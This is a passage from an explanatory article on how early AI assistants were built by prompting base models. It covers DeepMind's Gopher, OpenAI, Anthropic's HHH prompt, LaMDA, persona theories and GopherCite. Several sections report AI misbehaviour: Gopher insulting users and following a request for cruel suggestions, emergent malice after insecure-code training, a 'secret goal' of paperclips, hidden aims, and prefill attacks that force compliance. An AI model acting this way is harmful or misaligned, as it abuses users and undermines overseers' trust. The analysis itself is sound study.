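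The follow-up scores are poor partly because every URIAL example stops after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the trained version's 7.73. DeepMind's prompt is a single conversation of 13 exchanges, so this problem should affect it less, although few of its questions depend on an earlier answer.

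Zhao and colleagues also ran a cleaner version of DeepMind's comparison, giving a model the same examples either in the prompt or as training data. With Mistral 7B, the two methods had almost the same first-answer scores up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning scored higher beyond that. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to catch up. This partly supports the suggestion by Askell and colleagues that prompting is better with very few examples. But prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning gave better follow-up answers on both models.

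The quality of the examples mattered for both methods, and a less carefully made set gave clearly lower scores at every size. DeepMind's 5 billion tokens of dialogue were not selected with such care, so the tie in 2021 is weak evidence against fine-tuning on good data.

The kind of training seems to matter too. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, found that the base model EuroLLM 9B scored 4.27 out of 5 in English with URIAL, while its trained version scored 4.29. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 with training. They suggest that the difference comes from training on human preferences, which Llama had and EuroLLM did not. Prompting fell further short of training in smaller models. At 1 to 2 billion parameters, the prompted models averaged 2.83 and the trained ones 3.74, compared with 4.06 and 4.45 at 8 to 9 billion. Prompting was also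 less dependable in other languages. The prompted Llama's safety score was 1.24 points lower in Spanish than in English.

Assistant training can even make examples in a prompt more useful. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) compared the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on identical prompts for Banking77, a classification task. With one to five examples per category, the base model was near chance. It improved somewhat between 50 and 70, but the trained version stayed far ahead.

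Results from these base models may not apply to Gopher. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may include text from other language models. Some of that text could well be assistant replies, in which case a short prompt only has to elicit a kind of text the model has already seen. DeepMind collected Gopher's training text in 2020, before such replies were common on the web, so it was probably harder to make Gopher act as an assistant with a prompt.

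## Other prompted assistants of 2021

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also used opening text to give language models a character at about this time, but the length of that text varied widely. OpenAI's chat prompt for GPT-3 had one example exchange, and Anthropic's had 14 conversations. Google had trained its model, LaMDA, on dialogue, so a greeting was enough. No one tested these three approaches and DeepMind's against each other, so any comparison depends on the texts themselves and on what each developer measured.

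### OpenAI's single exchange

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 to software developers and published a guide to writing prompts for it. A partly Chinese copy of the guide, *文本补全* ("Text completion"), includes a complete chatbot prompt. The prompt opens with "The following is a conversation with an AI assistant" and describes the assistant as "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". It has one example exchange, with turns labelled "Human:" and "AI:", in which the human says hello and asks who is there, and the assistant answers that it is an AI created by OpenAI and offers to help. The prompt is about 35 words long and takes up a few dozen tokens of GPT-3's 2,048-token context window.

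According to the guide, the adjectives stop the model from straying. Without them, it might imitate the human it is talking to and become sarcastic. This is a reasonable worry, since the model continues whatever text it gets. The guide also recommends giving the model an identity, and suggests that a model told to answer as a research scientist in biology will answer like one. Another of its prompts uses a one-line description and four sample answers to create Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically.

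In the chat prompt, the assistant never refuses a request or admits to not knowing something. For factual questions, the guide recommends setting the randomness to zero and has a separate prompt with 11 worked examples. Six are ordinary, such as the capital of California. The other five ask about people or things that appear to be invented, such as "Devz9", and are answered with a question mark. DeepMind's prompt has no examples like these five, and its assistant confidently named the wrong tennis champion. At about 60 tokens per exchange, two or three examples of admitting ignorance would have added only about 120 to 180 tokens.

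The guide gives no measurements of how well the chat prompt works, but people did use it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on training GPT-3 to be a better assistant, includes the same opening in a list illustrating the prompts GPT-3's users sent.

### Anthropic's 14 conversations

Anthropic's prompt is about 4,600 words long, more than nine times the length of DeepMind's. Askell and colleagues call it the HHH prompt, for "helpful, honest, and harmless". Two of them, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote it in what the paper calls an ad hoc manner. The account jareddk posted the full text, along with the instructions for the people who judged the models, in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*.

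Anthropic's prompt, like DeepMind's, begins with a five-sentence description of the assistant, but Anthropic's is more cautious. DeepMind's assistant "always tells the truth", whereas Anthropic's "tries to avoid giving false or misleading information" and adds a caveat when it isn't sure. The description ends by limiting this caution so that the assistant remains useful.

The 14 conversations follow, separated by rows of dashes, with the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:". They contain about 55 replies from the assistant, compared with 13 in DeepMind's prompt. The subjects include salting pasta water, a famous physics abstract, an essay on the space program, a Python function, a daughter who criticises Thomas Jefferson, and a job interview. The longest conversation has 15 exchanges, more than DeepMind's entire prompt. In it, the assistant helps someone decide what to say about a friend's parenting,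 mostly by asking questions and restating what the user has said.

Because of the dashes in Anthropic's format, the real user's first message starts a new conversation. DeepMind's prompt is a single conversation that continues into the real one, so the model responds as if the real user were the person who has just asked about the French Revolution and a tingling leg.

Anthropic's prompt also shows the assistant expressing uncertainty, which DeepMind's prompt hardly does. When a user asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant suggests Google or Wikipedia because its memory is "a bit hazy". The user has no internet access, so the assistant phrases what it remembers as questions and asks the user to check. What it remembers is correct, including the winning party's 146 of 300 seats. In another conversation, it quotes a Yeats poem and then says it might not have it exactly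 right.

The prompt has no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request. The closest is a conversation in which a user asks whether women should stay home and be housewives. The assistant says it won't tell people what they "should" do, and offers to explain how different cultures have seen the question or to help the user think it through. When the user insists on an answer, it describes the United Nations' position on women's rights. DeepMind's assistant says that it was trained not to have opinions and changes the subject.

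Askell and colleagues describe the assistant in the prompt as "always polite, helpful, and accurate", but it makes mistakes. When a user says that Jefferson wrote most of the US constitution, the assistant does not correct the error, although Jefferson was in France when it was written. The assistant wrongly calls conformal field theories a modified special case of the strong force. In a programming lesson it capitalises the first word of a loop, so the code would not run. It also guesses that the Python language's name is arbitrary, when it comes from Monty Python. These mistakes probably have little effect on the model's manner, but they show that even careful authors find it hard to write thousands of words of example answers without errors.

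The HHH prompt was too long for Gopher's context window. Askell and colleagues' models have windows of 8,192 tokens, and in one experiment the prompt left room for about 1,500 tokens of other text. The prompt was therefore roughly 6,700 tokens long, more than three times the size of Gopher's window. This left Anthropic's users about as much room for conversation as DeepMind's users, who had about 1,250 tokens.

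### Human comparisons

Anthropic had workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chat with two of its models at once about any task they liked. The workers saw one reply from each model and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic warned them that the AI might make up facts and web addresses, and asked them to check if they could. It randomised the order of the two replies and slowed the faster model to the speed of the slower one, so that speed would not reveal which model was which. It collected about 6,000 comparisons, usually three to five per conversation.

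Most comparisons were between models of different sizes, all using the full prompt. Larger models generally won. The 52-billion-parameter model beat the 200-million-parameter one 84% of the time, but the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues don't think the two largest models are equally capable. They attribute the narrow margin to the workers, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. That may be right, but small differences in the evidence on prompts are open to the same doubt, because it came from the same workers.

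Anthropic compared its prompt, which had 14 example conversations, with a shorter version that had only one. The shorter prompt won 44% of the time with the 13-billion-parameter model and 47% with the largest, so the other 13 conversations helped only slightly.

Even this small advantage is uncertain. If Anthropic divided the comparisons evenly among the 14 pairings, each had about 430, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points. Pooling the two sizes gives an advantage of about four and a half points with a margin of a little over three, which looks more reliable, but comparisons from the same conversation aren't independent.

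Anthropic's paper claims, in its list of contributions, that people significantly prefer prompted models. Its experiment can't support that claim, because every model tested had either a prompt or training that imitated one. Anthropic left out unprompted models because they would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a turn. DeepMind's comparison also lacked an unprompted model. A useful baseline in both studies would have been a base model given only turn labels, with a program to cut off its replies.

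The honesty questions that Anthropic's researchers wrote are part of a set of about 200 that also covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompt improved the scores, especially for larger models. It helped even on the harmlessness questions, although none of its example conversations involves a harmful request. Askell and colleagues call this "mildly encouraging but unsurprising", since larger models are generally better at picking up what a prompt implies.

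### The effect on ability

A long prompt might make a model more polite but worse at its tasks. Askell and colleagues call this loss of performance an "alignment tax" and measured it by running the same tests on their models with and without the prompt. DeepMind did not publish a comparable test for Dialogue-Prompted Gopher.

For coding, Anthropic tested versions of its models that it had trained further on Python. The models wrote functions from a description, and software checked whether the functions worked. On both sets of problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. Askell and colleagues think the prompt confuses small models. This seems plausible, since the prompt contains thousands of words about topics such as pasta and parenting, and small models can't infer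 their purpose.

The better scores of the large models are harder to attribute to the prompt, because Anthropic also changed the wording of the problems. Instead of the bare problem that the unprompted models got, the prompted models got a human's request for help with a function, followed by the start of a reply in which the assistant claims to have tested the function and to know that it is correct. Code that follows such a claim may well be better than average in the training text, so that line alone could explain the improvement. Anthropic could easily have checked this with a short prompt containing only that line. The claim was also false, which is a problem in a test of an honest assistant.

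The toxicity test has the same problem. In the prompted version, the human asks for help completing a sentence in a non-toxic way, and the assistant promises a harmless completion. This direct request may explain part of the fall in toxicity.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a story, the prompt slightly reduced scores at every model size. Askell and colleagues found that changes to spacing and punctuation affected scores far more than the prompt did.

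### Training the prompt into the model

A 6,700-token prompt takes up most of the context window and requires extra computation in every conversation. Askell and colleagues avoid both problems with context distillation, in which they further trained the models they tested on TruthfulQA to behave as if they had been given the prompt.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of the prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context window. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context window gives a probability near 1 that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to expect such lists and will continue one with high confidence, but it has no reason to begin a new text with 64. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on 14 conversations learns to expect text like those conversations, including the human's side,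 whereas the aim is for it to act as if the conversations had just taken place.

Context distillation therefore trains the model to match probabilities. Let C be the prompt and X some other text. The original model gives X the probability p₀(X | C) when the prompt comes first. The new model, with parameters θ, sees no prompt and gives X the probability p_θ(X). Training adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

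where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q over the next token, it is the sum over all tokens x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)), and it is zero only when they are identical.

Suppose a user asks for a joke and the reply can only begin with "Sure" or "Why". The original model gives these probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the prompt, and 0.1 and 0.9 without it. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the unprompted probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to about 0.09.

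In practice, Anthropic did the following:

1. It put the HHH prompt and the label "Human:" before samples of other text. Half were ordinary training text, and half were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with "Assistant:" before the answers.
2. It ran the 52-billion-parameter model on each sample and stored the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens at every position, treating all other tokens as one more category.
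3. It trained models of every size to reproduce the stored probabilities without the prompt.

Because of the second step, the small models learned from the largest model's prompted behavior instead of their own. A distilled small model could therefore do better than the same model given the prompt, which might only make its answers worse.

Askell and colleagues say that workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, though their table of results gives 54% for both sizes tested. They call this weak evidence that distillation made the models somewhat worse. For most uses, that small loss would be worth accepting to free more than 80% of the context window. Distillation also had little advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt if two example conversations were added before each test question.

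DeepMind could have used the same method to free the 800 tokens its prompt takes up in Gopher's context window. Askell and colleagues also suggest that distillation, perhaps applied repeatedly, might allow prompts longer than the window, but they did not try this.

### LaMDA and Mount Everest

Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021 and published a paper on it in January 2022. It grew out of Meena, Google's earlier chatbot. The largest version has 137 billion parameters, about half as many as Gopher. Its training text included 1.12 billion dialogues and nearly 3 billion documents. Google then fine-tuned it on replies that people had rated for whether they were sensible, interesting and safe.

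LaMDA had learned to hold a conversation before anyone wrote a prompt for it, so the opening text only had to establish its role. In one experiment, Google's researchers began the conversation with a greeting in which the model introduced itself as Mount Everest and asked what the user would like to know. Raters then judged whether its replies were helpful and suited the role.

The researchers gave the same greeting to a version of LaMDA without the fine-tuning. It stayed in its role nearly as well as the fine-tuned model but was much less helpful. A sentence or two was enough to create a character in this case, but the result doesn't transfer directly to Gopher, because even this version of LaMDA had been trained on a large amount of dialogue.

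LaMDA could also use outside tools, including a search system, a calculator and a translator. A prompt can make a model talk as if it has such tools, as Dialogue-Prompted Gopher did when it offered to look things up, but the model can't use them unless someone connects them.

### Four openings compared

| | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Gopher, 280 billion | Seven models, 13 million to 52 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion |
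| Assistant training before the prompt | None | None | None | Dialogue data, then rated replies |
| Character | Helpful, creative, clever, very friendly | Knowledgeable, respectful, polite, inclusive, truthful | Helpful, polite, honest, emotionally aware, humble | Whoever the greeting introduces |
| Examples | One exchange | 13 exchanges in one conversation | About 55 exchanges in 14 conversations | None beyond the greeting |
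| Refusals in the prompt | None | Political opinions, medical advice | Verdicts on moral questions | None |
| Turn labels | "Human:" and "AI:" | "User:" and "Gopher:" | "Human:" and "Assistant:" | Format learned in training |
| Length | About 35 words | Under 500 words, about 800 tokens | About 4,600 words, 6,700 tokens | A sentence or two |
| Published measurements | None for the prompt | Toxicity; preference against a fine-tuned model | Preference, toxicity, truthfulness, coding, word prediction | Helpfulness and fit to the role |

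The table does not show that longer prompts work better, because the models differ too. The best evidence on length is Anthropic's test with one conversation instead of 14, which suggests that the first conversation provides most of the benefit. Nobody tested whether OpenAI's 35-word prompt would have worked nearly as well on Gopher as DeepMind's prompt.

### Dates and borrowings

The line in DeepMind's prompt about Joe Biden's inauguration "earlier this year" must have been written between 20 January 2021 and the paper's publication on 8 December. The phrase would be odd in January or February, so a later month is more likely. Anthropic says its prompt predates TruthfulQA, which appeared in September 2021. The company was founded in 2021, so the prompt probably dates from the first eight months of that year. Because these periods overlap, it is unclear which prompt came first.

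OpenAI's prompt is harder to date. The surviving copy of the guide says that the models' training data ends in 2021, so that version can't be much older than the end of that year. But *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), an unofficial handbook published in August, includes a chatbot prompt with a very similar opening line. The template was in use by that summer, and probably earlier, since books take months to write.

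The idea of steering a model with examples can be traced to the GPT-3 paper. Askell and colleagues cite it when they say that observations about large language models motivated their use of prompts, and Rae and colleagues compare their prompt to its few-shot method. Tom Brown and Ben Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, also co-wrote Anthropic's paper.

The shared wording has no documented source. DeepMind's prompt begins with the same five words as OpenAI's, "The following is a conversation", and in its last exchange the assistant discusses how clever and creative it is, two qualities also listed in OpenAI's prompt. DeepMind's researchers may well have seen OpenAI's template, since anyone experimenting with GPT-3 could have come across it, but the words are also a natural way to introduce a transcript. The origin of the label "Human:", which appears in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's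 prompts, is also unclear. Former OpenAI staff could easily have brought it to Anthropic, or the two groups could have independently chosen an obvious word.

The oddest similarity between the two prompts is that both include a user with tingling, in the right leg in DeepMind's and in the left hand in Anthropic's. DeepMind's assistant only refers the user to a doctor. Anthropic's says it has no medical training, but asks how long the tingling has lasted, goes through a list of emergency symptoms, and suggests an urgent care appointment. This is probably a coincidence, because neither prompt was public before December and tingling, which could be trivial or serious, is a convenient symptom for such an example.

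## Explanations of what the prompt changed

Dialogue-Prompted Gopher and plain Gopher share the same 280 billion parameters. Putting 800 tokens of dialogue before a question changes only the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each text and then discards. This turned a model that continued "What am I thinking?" as a diary into one that usually answers the question. Researchers have explained the change in several ways, which lead to different expectations about when the assistant will fail.

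### Conditioning a prior

Rae and colleagues at DeepMind explain the prompt's effect in half a sentence, writing that it "conditions the model's prior over responses". The prior is the set of probabilities Gopher assigns to possible replies when it has only the question. Conditioning replaces P(reply | question) with P(reply | prompt, question). For example, a reply saying that the assistant can't read minds goes from very improbable to quite likely.

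The explanation that the prompt changes the probabilities of Gopher's replies is true but not very informative, because any text has this effect, including a recipe. It doesn't show which replies will become more likely. It is mainly useful as a warning, which Rae and colleagues include, that the prompted model is still only a language model. The prompt gives Gopher a few facts and a manner of replying, but its ability to do arithmetic and most of its knowledge of history still have to come from its parameters.

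Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had a similar worry about their own prompt. They suspected that a prompt may only get a model to "imitate some interpolation of the training distribution", and never do better than the text it learned from. They wanted an assistant that is honest about what it can do, and feared getting one that sounds honest but implies, for example, that it can book a flight. Gopher makes the same kind of mistake when it offers to look things up.

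### A character in the text

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic also made the stronger claim that models given a suitable prompt "take on the style and persona implicit in the prompt" and mostly continue in that vein. The traits of a persona go together, so a reader who meets a patient, courteous character in chapter one expects him to be kind to a lost child in chapter five.

The pseudonymous writer Janus developed this idea in the essay "Simulators", published in September 2022. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers on AI safety had mostly discussed three designs: an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that models like GPT are none of these, and called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both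 rocks and people with plans but have no plans themselves. Similarly, one model can continue the letters of a saint or a swindler. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a related description, in which a dialogue system is engaged in role play.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give Anthropic's current version and credit both predecessors. They compare a base model to an author. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. They treat an assistant made with a prompt as another such character, whose lines reach a real user. On this view, later training refines the character, but the model is still its author.

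Marks and colleagues think it can be misleading to attribute beliefs or goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the character, as one does with David. This distinction is easy to lose because DeepMind used the name "Gopher" for both the model and the assistant in the prompt. When the assistant boasts of being a genius, the boast is a line of dialogue and poor evidence about the network.

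nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, tells the history of the character. The essay traces today's chat assistants back to Anthropic's 2021 prompt, which it treats as a kind of science fiction. The researchers wrote conversations with a helpful AI that did not yet exist, and a model then played the part. Because the script gave little idea of who this AI was, the model had to fill a gap at the centre of the character. The same could be said of DeepMind's prompt. Gopher's training text ends in 2020, so its examples of talking machines presumably came from novels, film reviews and articles about products such as Siri.

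Studies of the internals of newer models provide some evidence. Marks and colleagues report that the features active during assistant conversations include ones for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and for video game characters. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to being an assistant. This direction already existed in the base versions, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Activity patterns that Anthropic calls persona vectors control traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts, and both training and example text in the context window can shift them. This suggests how a prompt could change a model's character without changing its parameters. However, none of these studies examined Gopher, and recent base models may have learned about AI assistants from the web.

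### A toy calculation

A little arithmetic shows how a short prompt could have a large effect. It is a model with invented numbers, not a measurement. Suppose the texts that Gopher could be continuing have either a helpful assistant as the speaker or someone else. Let w be the weight on the assistant before the prompt, and let r be how many times likelier the prompt is if the assistant is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the weight after the prompt is

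w′ = w × r / (w × r + 1 − w)

With w = 0.05 and r = 200, this is 10 / (10 + 0.95), or about 0.91, so a character that accounted for one text in twenty now has most of the weight. A ratio of 200 is modest for a prompt with 13 exchanges, since each exchange needs to be only about 1.5 times more likely under the assistant (1.5¹³ is about 195).

| Weight before the prompt | r = 20 | r = 200 | r = 2,000 |
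|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The remaining 0.09 could explain lapses. In about 9% of conversations, the speaker labeled "Gopher:" would be someone other than the assistant, such as a bored blogger or a comic robot. Each reply is also evidence about who is speaking. If a rude reply is 20 times more likely to come from another speaker, the assistant's weight falls from 0.91 to about 0.34, and the next reply is more likely to be rude too. Perez and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which offensive replies led to more offensive replies.

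But a real prompt of nearly 500 words should be much stronger evidence than this. If each of the 13 exchanges were twice as likely under the assistant, r would be 8,192 and the remainder would shrink to about 1 in 430. That is too small to explain the 3.7% of replies that DeepMind's classifier flagged as offensive, even if many of them were false alarms.

The explanation can still work with a different assumption about who the other speakers are. Some characters would have written all 13 polite exchanges and would still insult a user who annoyed them. The prompt contains no annoying user, so it fits these characters as well as it fits the assistant DeepMind wanted, and r is 1. If they make up a tenth of courteous characters before the prompt, they still make up a tenth after it. Under this account, adding examples reduces that share only if some of them separate the two kinds of character,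 as a polite reply to an insult would.

### Following examples and instructions

The simpler explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that a dialogue prompt is another list of examples, like the translations given to GPT-3, with a few instructions at the top, and that larger models follow it better. Askell and colleagues also describe it this way, writing that larger models can "more efficiently recognize the implicit framing from the prompt". Rae and colleagues' suggestion about the prompt's words on respect also fits this explanation.

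The two explanations overlap a good deal, since recognising an implicit framing could be how a model settles on a character. Under both, larger models should behave better, so DeepMind's and Anthropic's results on model size don't show which is right. They differ on three points.

- **Traits that the prompt neither shows nor describes.** If the prompt picks out a character, the model should add whatever usually goes with that character. If the model is following examples, it should be unpredictable outside them.
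- **Spillover after a lapse.** Both accounts allow a rude reply to produce more rudeness, because the reply becomes another example. Only the character account implies that the assistant should then become less honest and less careful too.
- **The label.** Someone could rename the assistant HAL 9000, after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and leave every other word alone. For a model that follows instructions this should hardly matter. For one that picks a character, it could matter a great deal.

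The evidence on added traits somewhat favours the character account. Anthropic's prompt improved scores on harmlessness questions although it contained no example of a refused harmful request. Gopher's email address and its offers to search also suit a digital assistant and appeared in none of the prompt's examples. But the prompt does call Gopher highly knowledgeable and show it offering further help, so a model could also have produced these additions by extending the examples a little.

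The best evidence on spillover comes from training. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people, although no such wish appeared in the training examples. The wider change did not occur when the user's request in those examples explicitly asked for insecure code. This makes sense if training examples act as evidence about who is speaking, since someone who puts flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, unlike someone who does so on request. Nobody has published a matching test with Gopher's prompt. Such a test would need only a version of the prompt with one bad habit added and a set of questions about something else.

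### Ada Lovelace

Rae and colleagues include one conversation in which the assistant changes character on request. The user proposes a game in which the assistant pretends to be Ada Lovelace. It agrees and says, "I'm pretending to be Ada Lovelace, the world's first computer programmer!" Speaking in the first person, it correctly gives her year of birth as 1815 and names her parents as Lord Byron and Anne Isabella Milbanke. It describes the Analytical Engine as a hypothetical mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. When the user asks whether she knows Babbage, the assistant answers that he is a friend of her father's.

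That last answer is badly wrong. Byron left England when his daughter was a baby and died in 1824. Lovelace met Babbage herself in 1833, and she is famous for her notes on his engine. A model that could play Lovelace well would be unlikely to miss the most important professional relationship of her life. The description of the engine also reads more like an encyclopedia entry than something Lovelace would say about a project she worked on. Gopher seems to have done little more than restate facts from a short biography in the first person.

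When the user tells it to stop pretending, the assistant goes back to describing itself as an AI. This looks like good evidence that there is a character beneath the role it was playing. The opening announcement also suggests this, because only someone playing Lovelace would make it.

But a model that merely follows instructions would do the same, so the transcript fits both explanations. The user said to pretend, then said to stop, and asked "Who/what are you?" while the prompt's answers to "Where are you?" and "How do you work?" were still in the context window. Removing those two exchanges from the prompt and replaying the game would be a fairer test. If the assistant still went back to describing itself as an AI, that description could only have come from the preamble and the remaining hints.

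### One poem written, one refused

The instruction-following account fits less well with the replies to two identical requests for a rhyming poem about AI. Once, the assistant replied, "I think I would prefer to sing you a song." The other time, it introduced its work like a poet at a reading ("This one is about the subfields of AI") and wrote 20 lines that mention self-driving cars, the World Health Organization's fight against the coronavirus, and travel to Mars. The account does not explain why a model that could write the poem would decline.

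The refusal fits the character in the prompt, an assistant that turns down questions, offers alternatives, and ends by saying how proud it is of its creativity. A whimsical refusal would work as a joke from such an assistant. But a single unlucky sample would also be enough to produce the refusal. Once the model has sampled the tokens "I think I would prefer", it is very unlikely to go on to write a poem. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that force a model's reply to open with "Sure", which makes compliance the likely continuation whatever the character would otherwise have done.

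The easiest explanation for the poem's shortage of rhymes is that the network lacked the ability. Marks and colleagues distinguish a character's mistakes from its author's. If someone in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character ignorant or may not know any better. Gopher's assistant character had no motive for leaving out the rhymes, but the network may well have been unable to produce them.

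### Hostile replies

The assistant's hostile responses to users each fit fairly clearly under one of the two explanations. When it offered cruel suggestions because a user had said it was fine just this once, it was obeying the user. A model that is good at following instructions will also follow bad ones, so a second character isn't needed to explain this behavior.

The assistant called people idiots when they had asked harmless questions. Obedience does not explain this, because nobody had asked for abuse and the examples in the context window were all polite. It would be explained if the model was imitating a different speaker, such as an impatient web forum user, a type that must be common in Gopher's training text.

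Another candidate is the hostile AI of fiction. Marks and colleagues point out that many fictional AIs are bad role models. When they began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a much later model, with words about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". This is the stock goal of runaway machines in stories about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how the model's later training could have encouraged it. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text produced worse-behaved assistants.

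People disagree about how much such writing shapes real systems. In the comments on nostalgebraist's essay, evhub agreed with basically everything except the idea that talking about possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect. It is not known where Gopher's hostile speaker came from, but anyone with the 18,444 flagged replies could investigate by sorting them by whether the speaker sounds like a machine or a person. If most sound like a person, fiction about AI has little to do with the hostility.

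### Humans, dinosaurs and a distant galaxy

The two conversations about dinosaurs give the character account its clearest support in the Gopher record. In one, the assistant says, "I'm an AI, so I have to know about them." In the other, it claims that "we're descended from them". The biology is wrong, and the "we" is odd because an AI has no ancestors, so the speaker of that line is presumably human.

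Better-trained models still make this slip. Marks and colleagues show Claude Sonnet 4.5 explaining the craving for sugar with phrases like "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They think the network builds its assistant partly from human speakers, so the assistant sometimes talks like one. A more ordinary possibility is that the model copies the usual style of writing about evolution, which nearly always uses "we".

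The same dinosaur conversation ends with a line that supports the more mundane view. The assistant remarks that the ancestors of birds evolved "a long time ago, in a galaxy far, far away", the opening words of *Star Wars*. This can be explained without a character, because the rest of the line is a very common continuation of "a long time ago". Some of what the assistant writes comes from familiar phrases like this one, rather than from the prompt's instructions or its character.

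The main weakness of the character account is that it can accommodate such cases too. Marks and colleagues discuss several replies that don't sound like any human speaker's. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its private reasoning, told the user it was false, then apologised and said it was true. The researchers attribute this to the network failing to play a consistent character, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right. But if sensible replies are credited to the character and strange ones to the network's limitations, few transcripts could count against the account. For instance, Gopher's claim that 15 × 7 is 5 fits it no worse than a correct answer would.

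They say they don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, or whether the network might have aims of its own that the character only hides. nostalgebraist, whose essay did much to popularise the idea of the assistant as a character, published a post in April 2026 titled "llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)". Hidden aims are less of a worry for a base model in 2021, since there is little reason to think Gopher used the assistant character for anything beyond finishing the transcript.

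## From the prompt to Sparrow

DeepMind's next two question-answering systems used prompts mainly to get training started. GopherCite, published in March 2022, is a version of Gopher trained further to support each answer with a quotation from a web page. Sparrow, published that September, is a dialogue agent that DeepMind trained from Chinchilla, a newer and smaller model than Gopher, using people's judgements, written rules and web search. In both projects, the researchers prompted a base model, had people rate its replies and trained on the ratings. They also kept prompted models as baselines and had people judge their accuracy, which DeepMind never did for Dialogue-Prompted Gopher.

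### Answers with quotations

DeepMind's announcement of *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) shows why an answer without a source is hard to trust. When asked how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics, Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. Gopher made up the 1936 date, which looks no different from the two real ones. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives both dates.

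As Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, the system handles a question in four steps:

1. A program sends the question, unchanged, to Google Search and collects the top results.
2. It puts the question and as much of one page as will fit into the context window. The model writes an answer, the page's title and a quotation, with special markers between the parts.
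3. It repeats the second step, taking the pages in turn, until it has as many as 64 answers.
4. A reward model, which is a smaller model trained to predict people's preferences, scores the answers, and the program shows the user the best one.

While the model writes the quotation, the program allows only tokens that match the page, so the quotation is always exact. It may still be irrelevant, and it may not be the reason for the answer. The model writes the answer first:

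P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages)

So the model could answer from memory and then pick a passage that seems to fit. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing to prevent this.

No good collection of such answers existed, and paying people to write one is expensive. DeepMind instead gave Gopher a few examples in a prompt, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that contractors rated highly. Fine-tuning on these took only 60 training steps. The team then fitted the reward model to 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. They ran the whole cycle six times, using answers from each new model in the next round.

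Raters judged whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The table gives the percentage of answers that met both conditions. The fact questions come from Google searches, and the explanation questions from a Reddit forum.

| System | 115 fact questions | 121 explanation questions |
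|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gopher, model writes the quotation | Not tested | 20.7 |
| Prompted Gopher, software picks the quotation | Not tested | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Human-written answer and evidence | 83.5 | Not tested |

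Unlike Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, the prompted baselines here used a question-answering prompt that included search results. The better baseline did at least as well as the fine-tuned model's first answer, though its software chose from eight attempts. Most of GopherCite's advantage came from writing many answers and letting the reward model choose, which takes much more computation per question. The smaller gaps in the table are uncertain because the 90% margins are about six to eight points.

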